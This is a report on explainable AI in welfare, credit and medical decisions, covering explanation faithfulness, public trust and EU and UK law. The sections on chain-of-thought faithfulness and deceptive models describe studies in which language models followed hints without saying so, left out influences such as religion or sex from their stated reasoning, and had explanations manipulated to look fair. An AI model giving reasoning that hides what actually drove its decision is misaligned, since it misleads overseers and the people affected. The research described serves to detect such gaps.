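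Few agencies would go to such lengths, so ordinary unfaithfulness matters more in practice. It varies a great deal with the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on several models that fitted the same data about equally well. When the models predicted California house prices, both methods failed the faithfulness test 6% of the time. When they predicted wine quality from 11 correlated chemical measurements, SHAP failed 26% of the time and LIME 20%. On a related score, where random attributions get about 0, SHAP averaged 0.63 for the houses and 0.29 for the wines, so its explanations were much better than guesses in both cases. Records about people often contain correlated features too, so explanations of decisions based on them may be less faithful, as they were for the wines.

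The way analysts prepare data can also change an explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME when analysts group one numerical feature into bands, as an agency might group ages into decades. The paper notes that people who receive two different explanations cannot tell whether the difference is meaningful or an artefact of the method.

Counterfactuals can fail in a different way, by going out of date. Suppose the agency retrains its model, and the weight of late reports falls from 2 to 1 while the weight of address changes rises from 3 to 4. The claimant's record still scores 13, but having one fewer late report now lowers her score only to 12, so advice that was correct last year no longer works. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) surveys methods that look for changes likely to remain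 effective after retraining. This problem affects recourse much more than contestation, because an appeal concerns the model that made the original decision.

Two recent papers draw sweeping conclusions from such findings. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that people cannot really contest a decision through a post-hoc explanation, because they would be challenging an approximation of the model rather than the model itself. This objection is fair for LIME but not for every method. An agency can check a counterfactual by running its actual model on the altered record. The address-change explanation is true of the model, and it gives the claimant a reason to appeal. Leonelli would have experts specify the reasoning in advance, as the designers of interpretable models do, and use a language model only to extract facts and write up the result. Leonelli acknowledges that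 translating between the experts' specified reasoning and the language model remains an unsolved problem.

In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model reasons fairly. In their example, a lender approves two applicants who differ only in a protected characteristic, but its model counts debt more heavily against one of them. The equal outcomes hide this difference, which attributions might reveal. But the deceptive models showed that attributions can look fair when the model is not. This conclusion is more convincing than Leonelli's because it limits what an auditor may infer from a fair-looking explanation without dismissing a suspicious one.

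### How the methods measure up to the EU's AI Act

Institutions still have to choose an explanation method, and those in Europe must take into account the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, including faithfulness, stability and resistance to manipulation. They weighted the ratings by how strongly they thought each part of the Act requires each property. For explanations to affected people, SHAP scored highest, at 0.80 out of 1, followed by Anchors, which produces short if–then rules, at 0.68. SHAP also led for technical documentation and for the information that providers must give to organisations using a system.

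Five of the ten methods received the lowest mark for stability, including LIME and the counterfactual generator DiCE. An unstable counterfactual method can still be faithful. One run might produce an explanation based on the claimant's late reports and the next an explanation based on her address changes, and both would be correct. Having several different explanations may even help someone contest a decision.

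The scores are expert judgements, not experimental results. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and Sovrano and colleagues revised all of them using published research. They warn that a high score does not prove legal compliance. SHAP's top scores for faithfulness apply only when its values are calculated exactly, which is often impractical. Its 4 out of 5 for resistance to manipulation looks generous, since Slack and colleagues succeeded in manipulating its explanations.

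### When a language model writes the explanation

Agencies can now use a large language model to turn a decision into a readable letter. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) tested how useful such letters would be, using 20 models and seven sets of rules, including American rules on food aid, public housing and student aid. The models only had to explain refusals that the rules had already produced.

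In one case, a family had too many assets for public housing and also owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough to exclude it. A model correctly explained that the assets were over the limit. But if the family had reduced its assets and reapplied, the agency would have refused it again because of the home. Arunkumar V therefore tests whether changing the facts an explanation cites could reverse the decision. Where several rules applied, the strongest models' explanations passed this test 92% to 99% of the time, and the smallest models' explanations passed 23% to 70% of the time. When four or more independent reasons applied, even the strongest models averaged 84%.

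Checking that the stated reasons are true does not catch this failure. Language models acting as judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations as correct or nearly correct, but these ratings hardly distinguished useful explanations from useless ones. A strong judge model distinguished them much better when Arunkumar V asked it whether acting on the explanation would work. An official who reviews draft letters should ask the same question.

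The explaining model also needs access to the rules. Without them, one capable model's explanations passed 58% of the time instead of 97%, and for public housing the rate fell from 100% to 15%. An agency that asks a language model to explain the output of a system it cannot inspect should expect fluent letters that often mislead. The best results came from computing every reason from the rules and giving the model the complete list. Three smaller models given such a list passed 95% of the time on average.

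### Whether stated reasoning is the real reasoning

This remedy is not available when the language model itself makes or recommends the decision, because there is no separate set of rules from which to compute the reasons. Such models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and an official or a claimant could easily take this text, known as a chain of thought, as the explanation they want. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives three conditions for the text to be faithful. The reasoning must determine the answer, contain all the information from the request that affected the answer, and be something the model actually used. A model can derive its answer directly from the request and still produce a sensible chain of thought that did not affect the answer.

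Researchers have repeatedly found this kind of gap. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which researchers added a hint about the answer to the question, and the models often followed the hint without mentioning it. Other researchers found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem, and that models sometimes keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning structure, so a good result on mathematics problems is weak evidence that a model's reasoning will be faithful on benefit claims.

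The study closest to official decisions is *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven language models on job, loan and university applications. A program made pairs of applications that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's sex, then checked whether the decision changed and whether the model's reasoning cited the difference. An influence counted as unstated if it shifted decisions by a statistically significant amount and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

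In one test, a sentence about religion was added to loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one such pair of applications, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Across the three tasks, the unstated effects of sex favoured women, and those of race or ethnicity favoured minority applicants.

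These effects are fairly small, and the altered applications may have differed in ways the researchers did not intend. All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The method itself seems sound, because when Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants, their program detected 85% of the hidden preferences. They also found the same number of unstated influences in a model trained to reason at length as in a related model without that training.

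An official who read only one of the two loan decisions would find nothing wrong with it, however carefully they read the reasoning. To detect unstated influences, the agency has to run matched applications through the system and compare the decisions, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. It can do this without access to the model's internal workings.

Stated reasoning can still help reveal some mistakes. If it mentions two address changes, the claimant can object that she moved once. But if it omits her nationality, she cannot conclude that nationality played no part, just as a counterfactual that does not change race does not show that a model is free of racial bias.

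An official can also test a stated reason in a single case. *Position* (2026), which proposes training language models to be consistent with their own explanations, describes changing the factors given as decisive and checking whether the answer changes as it should. If the stated reason for flagging a claimant is late reports, the official can remove them from the file and run the system again. If it still flags her, either the late reports were not the real reason or the explanation left out another sufficient one. Either way, the official should not send her the explanation as it stands.

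## Whether explanations raise public trust

An agency that explains a decision to a claimant usually hopes she will trust its decisions more. Her trust may rise even if the explanation is false or empty, because she can rarely check it. Surveys in which people ask for explanations, and experiments in which explanations increase trust, therefore cannot show that the extra trust is deserved.

### What people say they want

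People want explanations when they don't have to give anything up to get them. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants in the US and the UK. In one, 170 Americans read about twenty real uses of AI and rated how important it was for each to be explainable, even if it performed accurately. The median rating was 5 out of 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings were about the same whether the AI made the decision or only recommended one. Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons later gave average ratings of about 3.7.

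Explanations mattered more to people when a decision had serious consequences or allocated a scarce resource. In several versions of five cases, such as allocating vaccines, 84 participants rated how important an explanation was. Their ratings were 0.85 points higher when the stakes were high and 0.49 points higher when the resource was scarce. Another 261 people thought explainability was important whether a model was right 60% or 90% of the time.

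The answers changed when people had to trade explainability against accuracy. In the last two studies, 112 people and then a representative sample of 1,344 Americans moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and more so when the stakes were high or the resource scarce, although these were the conditions that had made explanations seem most important.

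On average, respondents leaned only modestly towards accuracy, about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so a large minority probably leaned towards explainability. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that they described accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it more attractive. No institution faces the choice on the slider, because an AI that is never right is useless however well anyone can explain it.

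Two citizens' juries in the UK, with results published in 2021, each had 18 members who spent five days comparing three AI systems with different levels of accuracy and explainability. The jurors favoured accuracy in two healthcare cases, but valued explainability at least as much as accuracy in two cases outside healthcare. Some thought explanations would help people improve their future prospects, the idea behind recourse, and make bias easier to find and correct.

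In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) found a similar difference among 468 people, most of them British, a much larger sample than the 36 jurors. Participants imagined choosing a system for an organisation. System A was fully transparent and 75% accurate, system B was partly transparent and 85% accurate, and system C was not transparent at all and 95% accurate. Choices split almost evenly among the three overall, but the odds of choosing a more accurate system were about 1.9 times as high for diagnosing an eye disease as for screening job applicants or scoring credit, and about 1.7 times as high as for selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme. The setting and the other factors the researchers varied together explained only about 4% of the variation in choices, so the setting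 is a poor guide to what any one person will choose.

A Danish experiment seems to contradict the finding that people put accuracy first in medicine. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, asked 1,027 Danes to choose between imaginary hospital systems twelve times. The systems differed in six features, and the researchers worked out from the choices how attractive each version of a feature was and how much weight the feature carried. These are the four features that mattered most:

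| Feature | Most attractive version | Least attractive version | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | The physician is responsible (1.900) | The system is responsible (−1.900) | 46.8% |
| Explanation | As explainable as a physician's decision (1.106) | No explanation (−0.836) | 27.3% |
| Discrimination | Tested for bias (0.602) | Not tested (−0.602) | 14.8% |
| Performance | Significantly better than a physician (0.267) | As good as a physician (−0.319) | 6.6% |

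A system that matches a physician in both performance and explanation gets a total score of 1.106 − 0.319 = 0.787. A system that performs significantly better but offers no explanation gets 0.267 − 0.836 = −0.569. The typical respondent would therefore give up the better performance to get an explanation.

The performance options explain most of the contradiction. Ploug and colleagues assumed that no hospital would introduce a system worse than a trained professional, so the least accurate system they offered was as good as a physician. Their respondents gave up an improvement in accuracy in return for an explanation, but never had to accept worse care than they already had. Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,030 people in Germany for *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* and found that a hospital system's reliability explained up to 10.5% of the variation in people's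 ratings and its transparency up to 4%. Such weights depend on which options the researchers offer, so neither study can establish how much accuracy an explanation is worth.

The Danish scores also imply that, if they had to choose between the two halves of explicability, respondents would rather have someone who answers for a decision than an explanation of how the system reached it. An unexplained system with a responsible physician scores 1.064 (1.900 − 0.836), while an explained system that is itself responsible scores −0.794 (1.106 − 1.900).

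### Whether explanations make people more trusting

Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested explanations of government decisions in two scenarios: a refused visa application, where officials have little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have a lot. The experiments compared making the algorithm accessible to outsiders with explaining the decision. Explanations raised trust more than access did, and some of the added trust extended to the human official. The effects differed between the two scenarios.

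This result makes sense if most people cannot learn much from an agency's published algorithm. But Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the experiments in China in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"* and found that access to the algorithm also raised trust. They confirmed the effect of explanations and found that transparency mattered more where officials had more discretion. FORRT's page on *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, part of an atlas of replication studies, lists no other attempt and records this one's outcome as mixed.

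Dutch researchers Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer, Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues found a similar result with a police system that gives recommendations to citizens. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) reports two experiments, the second with 1,005 participants. Explanations of any kind increased people's trust and affected how they behaved. The researchers suggest that people may respond to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. If so, an agency could win people's trust with an explanation that tells them very little.

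*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports a study in which 213 participants received explanations of an optimisation program as pictures, as rules or in ordinary language. Trust rose by similar amounts in all three groups, but participants did not consistently rate the program as more understandable or predictable.

Explanations do not always raise trust. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) tested classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%. Explanations did not raise people's reported trust in any of them, and lowered it for the most accurate one. For that classifier, people reported the same trust on a questionnaire whether its explanations were faithful or random, but they followed its recommendations more often when the explanations were faithful.

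In a longer experiment, detailed explanations made people less willing to use a good system. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024) had 609 people manage an imaginary bread shop. Participants decided how many loaves to order each day without knowing how many customers would come, and they earned a bonus based on their profits. For 30 rounds, most of them could replace their own order with an AI's suggestion. They would have earned about 10% more by always following it.

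People who received no specific information about how the AI worked followed it 45.2% of the time, while those who learned both the reasoning behind its design and the steps of its calculation followed it 35.7% of the time. Altintas and colleagues think people who saw the steps came to believe they could do the calculation better themselves. Seeing a running comparison of the AI's profits with their own increased people's trust in the AI, but they did not follow it significantly more often than those who received no specific information.

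The bread shop study also shows that reported trust can be a poor predictor of use. When demand varied a lot, participants followed the AI 48.3% of the time and rated their trust in it at 3.82 out of 7. When demand was stable, they followed it only 37.5% of the time but rated their trust at 4.82. People facing unpredictable demand may have used the AI because they doubted their own judgement even more than the AI's.

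Average trust can also hide lower trust among the people most affected. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which people who did not receive welfare benefits overestimated how far recipients trusted AI to make welfare decisions, even when paid for accurate guesses. A hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly. A government that relies on surveys of the whole population could therefore overestimate how acceptable claimants find its system.

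### Trust in right and wrong answers

Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. An official who sees no explanations accepts 70% of each kind. When the agency adds explanations, she accepts 90% of each kind. She now makes 26 mistakes instead of 38, because she rejects fewer right recommendations, but she is no better at distinguishing right recommendations from wrong ones. If the model gets worse and only 40 of its 100 recommendations are right, she will make 58 mistakes with explanations and 54 without them.

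A person's trust would be warranted if explanations led them to accept more of the right recommendations and fewer of the wrong ones. To test this, researchers have to show people both good and bad recommendations, or both good and bad explanations, and compare their responses.

Psychologists have found that people are more likely to grant a request that comes with a justification, even an uninformative one. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested whether uninformative explanations from software could similarly increase trust. Thirty people used a food recommendation program that gave real explanations, empty ("placebic") ones or none. The empty explanations seemed to inspire about as much trust as the real ones, but with only 30 people in three groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between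 the two.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews later experiments, which produced mixed results. In one, empty explanations made people much more likely to agree with an AI classifier than no explanation did. In another, empty explanations raised trust only if people thought they came from a human. In a third, they made human moderators seem less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators. An empty explanation signed by an official may therefore reassure people more than the same words from a machine.

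Plausible but unfaithful explanations can also fail to persuade. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with help from an AI. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none, and participants tended to stick to their own intuitions. The result may not carry over to a claimant reading about a risk score, who lacks the kind of intuition that nearly everyone has about pop songs.

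*Beyond Satisfaction* also describes a better way to compare explanations than asking how people feel about them. Chess players who received explanations they could act on did significantly better on later tests than players who received empty ones. An agency could use the same approach by asking claimants which fact they would have to disprove to have the decision changed.

### When professionals follow a faulty model

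Professionals ought to be harder to mislead, since they can compare an explanation with what they already know. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and test results, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some cases included predictions from a normal model, and some included predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw images meant to explain the predictions.

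Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The normal model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with explanations. With the biased model, the improvement from explanations was small enough to be due to chance. The true benefit could plausibly be as high as 7.2 points, but even that would not make up for the 11.3 points lost.

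According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this had good reason to disregard the prediction. The explanations were faithful, but most of the clinicians who saw them apparently did not use them.

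Explanations may also add little when a model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw images explaining those predictions. The second gain was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

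Written explanations did better in a more recent experiment. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. Some had no help, and the others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

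Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors notice the model's mistakes, but their other results only weakly support this. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis, so some radiologists had better advice. The benefit remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. The benefit was no longer significant when the researchers included only cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, although this excluded many of the cases where GPT-4's help mattered most.

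When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, the radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time, about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis (30.6%). Those who saw a list gave the wrong diagnosis at the top of it 80.0% of the time. The advice was wrong on partly different cases in each format, so these figures are not strictly comparable. But they suggest that the reasoning did little to help doctors reject wrong answers, and that a list, which resembles good medical practice, may have made wrong answers more convincing.

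### When people would rather not know

An explanation cannot help an official catch a mistake if she chooses not to read it. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) studied this choice in an experiment where participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender issuing real $10,000 loans. An AI had classified one borrower as low-risk and another as high-risk. Participants could look at these predictions and, separately, at an explanation of them.

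In an experiment by Chan, described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants looked at the AI's predictions about borrowers, but only about 45% looked at the explanations. Some participants earned a fixed bonus, while others earned more if the borrower repaid. The second group was more likely to look at the predictions and less likely to look at the explanations, especially when they knew that the explanations could concern race and gender. When Chan replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details, the difference between the groups almost vanished. Participants seem to have been avoiding unwelcome facts about discrimination, not just saving themselves some reading.

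Participants had a reason to avoid the explanations, because those who learned that the AI penalised borrowers for being female or non-white were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. Other people disapproved of those who stayed ignorant. Altiorem's summary of *Preference for explainable AI* reports that participants could penalise loan officers who accepted biased recommendations, and that the penalties were 51% higher for officers who had chosen not to find out about the bias.

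In a second experiment, which removed the moral conflict, participants still undervalued explanations. An AI labelled a loan as high-risk, possibly because the applicant had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether this gap was the reason. Chan then told them, for free, that the applicant had spent the time earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because if the gap was the reason for the label, participants now knew that the label was probably too harsh. Yet their offers fell by 25.6%. Their offers rose, by 23.7%, only after someone had guided them through the logic.

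The same mistake could matter in a benefits office. Suppose an official knows that a claimant moved twice to escape a violent partner. She has the most to gain from learning that the claim was flagged because of address changes, but if Chan's result applies to her, she may think she already knows enough. An agency would do better to put the explanation in front of her and train her to compare it with what she knows about the case than to make her click to see it.

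### Which kinds of trust the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest for trust as a feeling, whether or not it is deserved. People who read about a government decision often trust it more if it comes with an explanation, and this result has been found in more than one country. Such trust may make a service easier to run, but an agency would not deserve it if the letter it sent explained nothing.

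There is less evidence that explanations produce warranted trust, and the experiments with faulty medical models count against the claim. People seem better at responding to performance they can see. In the 2019 experiment, they distrusted the classifier that was almost always wrong, whatever explanation came with it. In the bread shop experiment, the AI's profits increased trust more than an explanation of how it worked. A claimant can't judge performance this way, because she sees only one decision and may never find out whether it was right. Someone else has to measure the system's record, and she has to decide whether to trust them. This may be why the Danish respondents cared so much about having a responsible physician. But a right of appeal had only a small effect on benefit recipients, which suggests that promises of accountability are not enough either.

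Few of these studies observed real decisions. Nussberger and colleagues chose to measure attitudes because few people had yet been able to choose between real systems that differed in this way. Both Ploug and colleagues and Hunsicker and colleagues asked people to choose between imaginary systems, and the clinicians in the medical experiments diagnosed patients they would never treat. In Chan's experiment, where real loans were at stake, more than half of the participants did not read the explanation. This result is a good reason to doubt that people who call explanations important in a survey will use them at work.

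An agency could collect better evidence from its own cases. It could randomly send each claimant one of two kinds of explanation, have independent reviewers re-examine a sample of the files, and compare how often each group appealed against right and wrong decisions. The better explanation would be the one that led to more appeals against wrong decisions and fewer against right ones, even if claimants who received it reported less trust in the agency.

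## How much explanation the law requires

An agency in the European Union that chooses an explanation because it leads to better appeals must still give people the minimum the law requires. The fullest account of that minimum is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a judgment of 27 February 2025 by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. The judgment interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which binds both companies and public bodies.

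### A refusal over €10 a month

A woman identified in the judgment as CK wanted a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had found her not creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company appealed, arguing that its method was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019.

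The company had told CK her score and said that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her equal weight. This information suggested that her credit was very good, which did not fit the refusal. The company lost its appeal but still told her nothing more. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that she had already received enough information, so CK went back to court. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought she needed the formula, the value it assigned to each fact about her, and a list of scores that the same formula had produced over about a year. She could then check whether the company had told her the truth.

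The CJEU required only some of this. It held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form that lets her understand which of her data the company used. Neither an algorithm nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company cannot refuse on the grounds that its calculation is too complex to explain. Since the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, legal scholars had disagreed about whether it contained such a right, because the phrase "right to obtain an explanation" is in its preamble, not its binding articles.

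The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation as sufficient, which would tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. But they did not specify which change, so the company could choose the one that suits it unless the Vienna court asks for more.

The CJEU held that the explanation must cover what the company "actually applied" to reach its assessment, so a plausible account that doesn't match the calculation is not enough. CK has a separate right under Article 15 of the GDPR to see the data the company holds about her and check that they are correct. People like Aisha, whose bank had the wrong debt-to-income ratio, could use that right to find the error. But CK did not win a right to enough information to test the explanation herself.

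If the company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much CK may see. Austrian law had normally excluded access to trade secrets, but the CJEU ruled that a country cannot settle the matter in advance. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) calls the ruling a first step, since consumers still have no right to get the disputed information directly. They depend on officials to examine it properly, and in CK's case officials had already accepted an explanation that contradicted the refusal.

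### What legal experts made of real explanations

A month before the judgment, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) published *The explanation dialogues*, a small test of whether current methods could meet the GDPR's demands. They invented a bank that decided who got credit using an opaque model, which was right about 82% of the time. Nine legal experts completed a questionnaire while acting as the bank's in-house adviser, and the researchers also interviewed six experts for about half an hour each.

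Every expert saw a SHAP chart of how much each factor influenced the model's decisions overall, and two of the following three explanations of a single refusal. The first was a SHAP chart for that applicant. The second, from the counterfactual generator DiCE, showed two altered applications that the model would have approved. The third, from the LORE method, gave one rule that explained the refusal and another that would have led to approval.

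Most of the experts found the explanations hard to understand and unsuitable for judging whether the decision was lawful. The overall chart did worst, partly because it contained nothing about the customer. The experts were evenly split on whether the individual SHAP chart would let a customer contest the refusal, though one thought customers could do so "even if they do not understand the explanation". Several experts wanted plain text instead of charts. Each expert saw explanations of a correct refusal and a mistaken one, and gave much the same answers about both.

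DiCE produces the kind of information that the CJEU suggested might be enough. A small majority of the experts who saw its explanations thought they would help a customer contest a refusal. But most thought the explanations would be unclear to an average customer and would not show whether the decision was lawful and fair. One expert wrote that the explanation "seems great to make a customer happy" but did not help to assess discrimination.

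Only six people rated DiCE, and the customer was imaginary, so the study cannot show how often such explanations fail. The experts may also have had difficulty partly because whether a refusal was lawful can depend on the bank's contract terms, or on how it treated other applicants with similar finances, which an explanation of one applicant's result does not include. A counterfactual might therefore meet the GDPR's requirement without giving a lawyer grounds to challenge the refusal.

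### When a score counts as a decision

CK could demand an explanation because a machine had made the decision about her. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with the person's explicit consent, or authorised by EU or national law. Organisations relying on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, as is likely for a welfare agency, that law must contain suitable safeguards. The right to an explanation of the logic applies to these automated decisions, so an organisation has a reason to argue that a human made the decision.

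A lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. If SCHUFA was right, nobody owed OQ an explanation of the score, because SCHUFA had made no decision and the lender didn't know how the score had been calculated.

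The CJEU (2023) rejected the argument. It held that a "decision" can include a score that predicts whether someone will pay, and that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

The court set no percentage for "draws strongly". A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores is in effect basing its decision on the score alone. The agency would have a better argument that the bank decides if loan officers read payslips and approved 40 of those applicants. By this reasoning, a European government that used a tool like the Australian one would struggle to claim that an official had made the decision, because the algorithm's output determines the outcome there in practice.

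### The AI Act's right to an explanation

An organisation can still avoid the GDPR's duty to explain by giving an official real influence over the outcome. Article 86 of the AI Act covers many of these decisions, because it applies whenever an organisation bases a decision on a system's output, even if a person makes the final choice.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, lets a person ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system (the deployer) for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The system must be listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes systems for credit scoring, hiring and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental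 rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt, EU or national law can create other exceptions, and the article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* compares the AI Act's wording with the GDPR's "meaningful information about the logic involved". Under the AI Act, a person learns more about how the organisation used the system, but perhaps less about how the system works. A bank might comply by telling an applicant that a purchased score and her existing debts both counted heavily against her. It may be unable to say more, because the seller has not told it how the score works. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively.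 That would require more than saying that the bank used a score.

The date from which people can use this right is less clear. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual on the Austrian social ministry's website, gave it as 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. But the official text on EUR-Lex postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and the European Commission's *Article 86* shows that Article 86 is in Chapter IX, under "Remedies". The amending regulation doesn't change the article or its date, and *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that obligations the regulation does not specifically address keep their original dates. The Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), so on paper the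 right already applies.

A bank could nevertheless argue that the right has no effect yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the EU has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which anyone can consult. The bank's argument looks somewhat stronger, because the classification rules also exempt some of the systems on that list, but the text does not settle the question.

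Under the amended Article 111, high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules take effect are exempt from the Act unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this would let a bank keep using a credit model it bought in 2027 without ever owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, so people who deal with a welfare agency would eventually be better protected than people who deal with a bank.

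### When a British official signs the decision

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since changed its rules on automated decisions. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) describes the safeguards in the new Article 22C, in force since 5 February 2026. They cover significant decisions that use personal data and are based solely on automated processing. The person affected can receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

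None of this applies if a human is meaningfully involved, even when the system strongly influences the outcome. This is a large gap, because people who review a system's advice do not always correct its mistakes, as the experiment with clinicians and a biased model showed.

Huq argues that an older rule of public law can fill part of the gap. The rule requires a minister to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Lord Diplock, a judge in Britain's highest court, stated it in a case about school selection. In 1976 the Education Secretary ordered the council of Tameside, near Manchester, to go ahead with a plan to replace its grammar schools. The newly elected council wanted to keep them, but the minister doubted that it could select pupils in time because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The court ruled against the minister, who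 had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without the teachers.

On Huq's account, an official who relies on an AI recommendation has a similar duty. She must look into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case, and the more she relies on the system, the more she must find out about it. Suppose software flags 1,000 benefit claims as suspicious and only 300 turn out to be fraudulent. An official who treats a flag as strong evidence without knowing this lacks a fact central to her decision. She could learn it from past results, even if the model is opaque.

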